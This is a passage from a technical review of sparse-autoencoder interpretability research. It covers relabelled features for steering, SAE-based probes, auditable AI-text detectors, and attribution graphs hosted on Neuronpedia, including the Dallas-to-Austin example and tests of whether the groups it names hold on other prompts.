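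Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement when comparing their filtered features with the original benchmark results. Filtering improved the score over their own rerun by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the improvement came from unexplained differences between the two runs, perhaps in the sampled instructions or the judge. The filter also drops concepts whose features steer badly, so the higher average doesn't help someone who needs one of those concepts. The scores for prompting and the other methods cover all concepts.

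*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly correlated with the desired behaviour are not the best choice for steering. Features whose directions resemble that of a linear probe often steer about equally well, so when a concept is split across several features, it may help to include several of them.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also replaced Neuronpedia's labels, but kept the Gemma Scope dictionaries. As labels they used tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each tag, they looked for a feature that fired often in posts with the tag and seldom in others. They excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that fell below a low threshold on the output score, then took the 50 best matches. They also tuned the strength separately for each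 feature.

SAE steering then came close to AxBench's LoRA score of about 0.6 for this model, but still scored below prompting. A random sample of 100 features with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as in AxBench. The judge found the tagged concept almost as often in steered texts as in prompted ones, so the new labels were mostly accurate about the features' effects. Dropping the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference, so matching features to human tags was enough to find many that steer well.

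The comparison with LoRA favors the SAE, since Jørgensen and Hansen didn't rerun LoRA on the new concepts. Those concepts were probably easier, because prompting also scored higher on them than on Neuronpedia's labels. The choice of features mattered as well as the wording, since the selected features did better than random ones even when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels.

So AxBench's lowest scores are partly due to bad labels and unsuitable features, and careful selection can recover much of the loss. None of these studies found a reason to use SAE steering where prompting is available. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it useful mainly in research, for testing whether a label is true.

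### Probes in difficult conditions

Detection looks more promising for SAEs. If a dictionary has already separated a model's concepts, a classifier built on its features might need fewer training examples or be less affected by bad ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline was on the front page or whether an athlete played basketball. Most of the tests used Gemma Scope features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

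Their SAE probe is a simple classifier trained on the features, usually 16 or 128 of them, whose average activation differs most between the two classes. The researchers compared it with five standard classifiers trained on the model's ordinary activations. To avoid choosing methods by their test results, they tried every method on each task, kept the one that did best on validation data, and reported its result on new test data. By this measure, SAE probes are useful if adding them to the set of available methods improves the final result.

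With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the conditions harder:

- **Little data:** from 1,024 training examples down to 2.
- **Unbalanced classes:** between 5% and 95% of the examples in one class.
- **Wrong answers:** up to half of the training answers flipped at random.
- **Changed text:** eight tasks in which the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

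Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced, although the procedure chose them for up to 40 tasks. Validation data would have been misleading in the other two conditions, so the researchers compared one SAE probe with ordinary logistic regression. The SAE probe didn't help when the data contained wrong answers, and it often did worse than logistic regression on changed text.

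Kantamneni and colleagues mainly reused the dictionaries. For the changed texts, they chose a dictionary because Neuronpedia had labels for it, but they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new labels for the features they examined. In a task to spot the phrase "living room", OpenAI's o1 model ranked the features by their new labels, putting "mentions of living rooms" first and one about scientific experiments last. Keeping only the top feature raised the probe's score on translated text by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Labels can therefore help repair an SAE probe, but this doesn't show that the repaired probe beats a simpler method. The researchers also tried using SAEs to find flaws in datasets, but could do as well with ordinary probes.

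Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, had helped build Gemma Scope, so the results are hard to attribute to unfamiliarity with the dictionaries. The findings also fit the negative results that led Google DeepMind's team to deprioritize basic SAE research in 2025.

### Uses reported in 2026

The more positive reports of 2026 are less focused on beating a baseline. One is the Qwen Team's account of using Qwen-Scope for tasks ranging from steering to further training. The team had just built the dictionaries, so it had no earlier labels to reuse. Its account is evidence that a developer can fit SAEs into its own work, but weaker evidence that the released version would save an outsider time.

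The case for using sparse dictionaries is stronger in detecting AI-written text, because users need to know the reasons for a decision. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used Gemma Scope dictionaries at four layers of Gemma 2 2B. They recorded each feature's highest activation in a document and trained a simple weighted classifier on these values. A teacher or editor can then see which features contributed most to the classifier's decision and read their labels.

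The researchers reused the dictionaries but wrote new labels with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even for the version that left the SAEs unchanged. They scored each label by how well a model could use it to rank documents by the feature's activation, and in the main filtered version kept only features with a score above 0.7. The table gives the chance, in percent, that each detector ranks an AI-written text above a human one:

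| Detector | Texts like the training data | New test texts | RAID, a separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned | 99.8 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| Grammar and style features | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Original SAEs, filtered labels | 95.2 | 88.2 | 93.0 |
| SAEs trained further on the detection texts, filtered labels | 96.9 | 95.3 | 94.5 |

The fine-tuned model was best on familiar text, but the adapted SAEs did better on new text, and their results also came with explanations. The main comparison leaves out a simple classifier on Gemma's ordinary activations, which was the most important baseline in the probing study. The SAEs' advantage on new text might therefore come from not fine-tuning the model, and an ordinary probe might have the same advantage. As in earlier work, Dugan and colleagues claim that the main benefit is interpretability, not accuracy.

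In the first test, Gemini received one feature label at a time and rewrote documents to remove only that feature. If the labels are right, removing an important feature should change the verdict more than removing a minor one. The rank correlation between a feature's importance and the change in verdict was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for a broader collection of texts. In the second test, Gemini rewrote whole AI-written documents to disguise them. Asking it only to sound more human changed at most 8.7% of the verdicts. Giving it the list of active features and three rounds of rewriting changed 60% to 100%. The extra rounds helped, but even after one round, the list changed more verdicts than the general requests did.

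All the trained detectors were nearly perfect on peer reviews, but the labels also showed that some of the strongest clues were trivial, which could not be seen from the accuracy figures. One feature, for double colons after bold section headings, fired in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 by GPT-4o. An auditor who reads the label can decide whether a habit like that is fair evidence against a reviewer.

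That decision depends on how exact the label is. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn some of the labels into text-search patterns and compared the matches with the features' activations. About half the labels were almost perfect, and the others were too broad to varying degrees.

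## Attribution graphs hosted on Neuronpedia

An attribution graph is meant to explain how active features work together to produce an answer to one prompt, which a list of those features doesn't do. It shows which features influenced which others and the output. Since May 2025, anyone has been able to make one on Neuronpedia, with the site's stored labels on the nodes. Labels matter more in a graph than in a search, because a three-step explanation fails if any one of its labels is wrong.

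### How a graph is made

Anthropic researchers introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Two of the company's fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, then wrote an open-source library for it, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer*. The library makes a graph in five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier one. Also record the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise its activations.
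2. Replace every MLP with a transcoder, which imitates the MLP's output using a few active features.
3. Add error nodes, which hold the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and scaling factors at their recorded values, and compute how much each node contributes directly to each later node.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

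The error nodes make up for whatever the transcoders miss, so these substitutions don't change the model's output on this prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026) explains this while adapting the method to diffusion models.

Freezing makes everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is then the source's activation times a weight:

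$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = e_t^{\top} J\, d_s$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ its decoder vector and $e_t$ the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J$ carries the source's output to the target's input through the residual stream and the frozen attention. If both features are on the same token, and we ignore attention and normalisation, $J$ changes nothing and the weight is the dot product from the first section. Otherwise $J$ depends on the attention patterns, so the weight between two features can differ from prompt to prompt. In a cross-layer transcoder, a source has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, and the edge weight is the sum of their contributions.

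The incoming edges, plus a constant, add up to the target's value before its activation function. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" has three inputs on a prompt about Dallas:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| The word "Dallas" itself | – | – | 1 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.5 |

With a constant of −0.5, the total is 4, and the Texas feature contributes three quarters of it. Setting the Texas feature to zero would lower the total to 1, so the Austin feature would no longer fire if its threshold is 2. Researchers can therefore use a graph to make predictions and test them by changing features in the real model, though the results may differ because attention can change too.

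The library works backward from the most likely next tokens, taking enough of them to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. The full graph is too dense to read, so the user chooses how much of the influence to keep. If six nodes accounted for 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 6% and 4% of the influence, a setting of 80% would keep the first three.

### From Dallas to Austin

The standard example is the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could answer "Austin" by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or by using a learned direct association between the two cities. Hanna and colleagues made a graph for this prompt on Gemma 2 2B, labelled features by hand and found some for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention.

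In the public version of the graph, a user has pinned 22 feature nodes. They represent 21 different features, one of which is active on two tokens. The user sorted 19 of the nodes into five named groups, which researchers call supernodes:

| Group name | Nodes | Token where they are active |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 5 | "capital" |
| state | 2 | "state" |
| Texas | 6 | "Dallas" |
| preposition followed by place name | 2 | "is" |
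| capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | "is" |

In this reading, the model identifies the state at the word "Dallas". At the last word, it combines the state with the request for a capital.

To test the reading, Hanna and colleagues made a second graph with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas features' activations by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values. The model's top answer changed from Austin, at 44.1%, to Sacramento, at 30.3%, while Austin fell to 8.7%. (The chart of these results gives a slightly different prompt, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in".)

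The change to Sacramento is better evidence than the loss of Austin, because many disturbances could make a model lose the right answer, but few would make it name the capital of the state whose features the researchers had strengthened. The intervention was very strong. It pushed features to negative values, which transcoder features never have in normal use. The test therefore shows that these features can control which state the model uses, but not how much they matter at their ordinary values.

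The graph also doesn't rule out the direct association. In their August 2025 review, *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma 2 2B both used the Texas step and had shortcut paths from Dallas to Austin.

### What users can make and share

Anthropic announced the hosted service in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* on May 29, 2025. Anthropic fellows had worked with Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. The first graphs used Gemma Scope's transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. Visitors type a prompt, receive a graph a few seconds later and can hover over any feature to read its label. They can then pin nodes, group and name them, save the result and share it as a link. Researchers who use other models or methods can upload their own graphs.

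Neuronpedia added steering to its attribution graphs in August 2025. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) used it to test the Dallas graph. Suppressing the "capital" group made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" group made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. The second result is informative because the model still named a state capital, but for the wrong state. Lin calls such tests strong evidence but not proof.

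The same update added Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, with prompts limited to 64 tokens and no steering at first. This limit excludes most of what people use reasoning models for. Longer prompts are a general problem for the method because the number of active features grows with the length of the text. The library can handle models with up to 14 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues say that Neuronpedia was adding circuit tracing for Gemma 3 with the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders.

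Users generated almost 5,000 graphs in the first 15 days, up to June 13, 2025, according to Lin. The August review gives a total of over 7,000, so users made only about 2,000 more in the next eight weeks or so. These totals count every graph generated, so they don't show how many are public or have named groups. Neuronpedia's menus initially featured a small selection, made up of the library's Gemma examples and Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

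Probably no one has carefully read most of the 7,000 attribution graphs. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours per prompt. At that rate, reading them all would take 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work.

### What the joint review replicated

The August review brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research. By then, groups outside Anthropic had reproduced many of the original findings and built their own versions of the method, including an EleutherAI library called Attribute. Lindsey and colleagues describe the graphs as generally sensible, though some parts were missing and others nobody could interpret. The results were often less exciting than those for Claude 3.5 Haiku because both the models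 and the tasks were smaller.

One study described in the review examined how Llama 3.2 1B processes an ambiguous opening such as "Because the suspect changed the file". The file may be what the suspect changed, or it may be the subject of the next clause. The researchers used graphs to find features for the end of a clause and for the subject of a sentence, and changing these features changed how the model continued. This is more useful than another Dallas graph because it shows something about how the model handles a kind of sentence.

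Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* is the best check on accuracy because it used a task that researchers already knew the circuit for. GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Goodfire says it chose this task because the circuit relies heavily on MLPs, which transcoders are designed to analyse.

The graph had interpretable features that helped with the task, but its explanation differed from the earlier one. Some features worked only for a narrow range of years. One fired when the year ended in a number close to 11, and promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Others promoted large numbers regardless of the year. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use in this task. The review attributes the narrow features to sparse transcoder training, which rewards specific features.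 Part of what the graph showed may therefore have come from the dictionary.

The same doubt applies to rhymes. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seemed to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the "-ent" rhyme itself. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model really combines several rough rules or the transcoder split one rule into several features.

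### What failed

The review's most serious criticism is that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation. Graphs of addition instead show features that work like entries in a lookup table, each for certain combinations of inputs. Even if every one of those features had an accurate label, a reader would still miss the rule that connects them.

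A second limitation is that each graph covers only one prompt. It can show how the model computed 57 + 39, but not how it adds in general. The reviewers call graphs "execution traces" for this reason. A graph can suggest mechanisms to look for on other prompts, but it can't establish how common they are.

Finally, error nodes were often so prominent that nobody could trace the important parts of the computation. An error node has an effect but no features, so it can't be given a feature label.

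### How much of the computation a graph captures

Researchers use two scores to measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that passes through no error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged across nodes with more weight on influential ones.

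The first score is usually much lower because errors compound along a path. If the output depends on a chain of three steps, and 20% of the input at each step comes from an error node, the completeness score is 0.8, but only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of the influence gets from prompt to output without passing through an error node.

For GPT-2 small, the review reports a replacement score of 0.723 with one set of transcoders. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports more than 0.80 with cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2. Those scores describe graphs before anyone has selected features to explain. Once a user pins a few features, everything left out counts as error and the scores fall. Birardi and Paulo report a replacement score of 0.30 and a completeness score of 0.70 for the five-group reading of the Dallas graph, so the familiar explanation involving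 Texas accounts for less than a third of the influence in that graph.

A perfect score wouldn't mean that a graph explained everything, because the score is computed with attention patterns frozen and doesn't measure whether the graph explains them. Olah's caution that transcoders may not use the same mechanism as the MLP also applies.

Several teams tried to raise the scores by improving the transcoders. In the review's tests, cross-layer transcoders did better than single-layer ones, but not dramatically. Training transcoders further to match the whole replacement model's predictions to the original model's brought the predictions closer but lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. The review found that the best way to get a sparse graph was to train with 5 to 10 times as many active features as wanted in the end, then prune the excess. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets layers share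 one budget of active features instead of giving each layer its own. On 100 prompts, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008.

The tests are also relevant to Gemma Scope 2, which has many skip-transcoders. In GPT-2, skip-transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs better than ordinary transcoders but generally had lower replacement scores. In Llama 3.2 1B, they had a small overall advantage. The reconstruction figures a builder reports are therefore a poor predictor of which dictionary will give the most complete graphs.

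### Adding attention

The original graphs don't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. In the Dallas example, a graph can show information about Texas moving from "Dallas" to the last word, but it doesn't explain why the last word attends to "Dallas". In some tasks, the hard part is determining which words to attend to, and the graphs leave that out.

Anthropic researchers addressed this later in 2025 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their series of online papers. They traced attention patterns back to the features that caused them and calculated how much each attention head contributed to an edge. This let them confirm some hypotheses from their earlier graphs that they had been unable to check.

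OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, replaces the attention layers as well as the MLPs. For attention, it uses low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. A Lorsa imitates an attention layer with units that are meant to be individually understandable. Ordinary attention heads often aren't, possibly because they mix several behaviours, as polysemantic neurons do. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, the team combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model. The resulting graph showed how the model continues a repeated sequence, but the model was too limited to show much else.

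Since April 2026, visitors to Neuronpedia have been able to make such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Attention units appear as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Lin and colleagues explain that the site lists, for each triangle, the pairs of features that made one token attend to another. A Dallas graph could then show why the last word attended to "Dallas". The announcement gives no replacement scores, so it isn't clear how much more of the computation these graphs capture. The attention units also need labels, in addition to the transcoder features.

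Attention can involve a very large number of token pairs. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* reduces this number by training GPT-2 further so that each token attends to fewer others. Across ten graphs, accounting for 90% of attention's contribution took 16.1 times fewer token pairs than in the original GPT-2. The graphs are easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, not the original.

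### Whether the findings hold on new prompts

Birardi and Paulo ran the largest test of whether findings from one graph apply to other prompts. They first automated the grouping of a graph's features. They recorded each feature's activations on four or five new prompts about the same concepts, then used fixed rules to assign it a role and a name. Features with the same role and name form a group.

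The extra prompts can correct a label that looks obvious from one graph. One feature fired weakly, at 3.6, on the word "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt, so someone who saw only that prompt might label it "is". On the other prompts, it fired on "is", "the" and "as", but always just before the word "capital", with activations as high as 63. Its label under the rules was "Say (capital)".

For Dallas, the method put 458 features into eight groups, which had a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.30 for the user's groups. The scores aren't a clean comparison between a program and a person, because the program grouped about 20 times as many features and the two graphs seem to use different dictionaries. Birardi and Paulo used a cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features, or nearly 100,000 per layer, while every feature number in the user's graph is below 16,384, which fits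 the narrower Gemma Scope transcoders.

The researchers then tested the groups on prompts about the other 49 states. In each prompt, they suppressed the features for its own state and amplified features from the Dallas graph, to see whether the model would answer "Austin":

| Features amplified | Average number per run | States where a run succeeded | Share of runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
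| Automatic groups | 96.5 | 40 of 49 | 30.1% |
| The user's groups | 4 | 38 of 49 | 26.2% |
| The 100 most influential | 100 | 6 of 49 | 12.2% |
| The 21 most influential | 21 | 3 of 49 | 6.1% |
| The user's groups, names shuffled | 3.4 | 0 of 49 | 0% |

The user's groups worked about as well as the automatic ones with far fewer features. Although the groups were named for a single prompt, they had the expected effect on most of the other prompts, which is the best evidence that an interpretation of a hosted graph can be reused. Shuffling the names is a useful control because it keeps the features and the number of attempts the same. The names evidently helped the researchers pick the right features to amplify.

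The third column exaggerates the gap between the groups and the most influential features. The researchers tried up to seven combinations of groups for each state and counted a success if any of them worked, but the influential features had only one combination. The last column doesn't have this problem, and it shows the user's groups doing a little over twice as well as the 100 most influential features. But it also includes combinations that had little chance of working, so a fair comparison is probably somewhere between the two columns.

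Using the automatic groups throughout, Birardi and Paulo also tried swaps between every pair of states and in three other subjects:

| Subject | Pairs | Successful swaps | With random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These figures count the best combination of groups for each pair, at a strength the researchers found by search. Some combinations amplify features for the answer, so a successful swap isn't always evidence for the middle step, such as Texas. Each layer had as many random features as labelled ones. In three of the four subjects, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, although they rarely produced the intended new one. Suppressing a model's original answer is therefore easy,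 so tests that only switch a group off are weak evidence that the group's name is accurate.

The failures also showed that some names were too specific. When the researchers replaced Vermont with Kansas, the model answered "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital. They concluded that the Kansas group seemed to represent Kansas cities in general.

The questions on all four subjects have the same two-step form, and each subject has one fixed wording. The results show that the groups work for other states, books and companies, but it is still unknown whether they work for differently worded questions, longer texts or other models.

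### Comparing many graphs at once

Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine the circuits for many prompts into one account of how a model does a task. Circuit-Motifs, a tool by Michael J. Kenney, instead compares graphs by how their nodes are connected. It uses network motif analysis, which biologists developed to study networks such as those that control genes. This method counts small patterns of connections and checks whether each is more common than in randomly rewired networks.

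In the Dallas graph, Dallas influences Texas, Texas influences Austin, and Dallas also influences Austin directly, a pattern biologists call a feedforward loop. Circuit-Motifs can count these loops in any graph that uses Neuronpedia's format, so it can process thousands of graphs without anyone naming a feature.

For the same reason, it can't show whether two graphs use the same concepts. A graph that goes from a painting to its painter to a first name could have the same loop. The way the graphs are made also guarantees some patterns. For example, influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so no graph can contain a directed cycle. The tool is probably most useful for picking out unusual graphs for people to read.

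### Whether graphs have corrected any labels

The names a user gives to groups of features appear only in the graph. The public Dallas link contains these names and the list of features in each group, so anyone with the link can see them. The features' own pages and a label search for "Texas" show only the labels that Neuronpedia has stored.

In the Dallas graph, feature 5943 in layer 21 belongs to the group "capital cities / say a capital city", but the June 2025 labelling method relabelled it "cities". The new label leaves out what the graph's user had suggested, that the cities are capitals and that the feature makes the model name one. The group name covers four features and might not be right for this one, but someone who looks up the feature won't know that there is anything to check.

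Copying group names to feature pages automatically would be a mistake, because some features respond to several unrelated things. A user may put such a feature in the "Texas" group because Texas is the only one of those things that matters in a particular prompt, but "Texas" would be wrong as a general label. Before changing a label, someone would have to test the feature on other texts, as Birardi and Paulo did for "Say (capital)".

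Graphs have influenced the stored labels in one general way. Lin wrote the new labelling method partly because long labels took up too much room in the crowded graph display, and the labels it produced became the default in graphs. The change applied to a whole set of features and didn't come from what anyone had learned about a particular feature by reading a graph.

Neither the joint review nor Birardi and Paulo's study describes anyone reading a graph, finding that a stored label was wrong and correcting it. Visitors to the site can already comment on a feature page or request a new label, which is most of what such a correction would require. A comment on feature 5943 with a link to the Dallas graph would let the next user see both readings.
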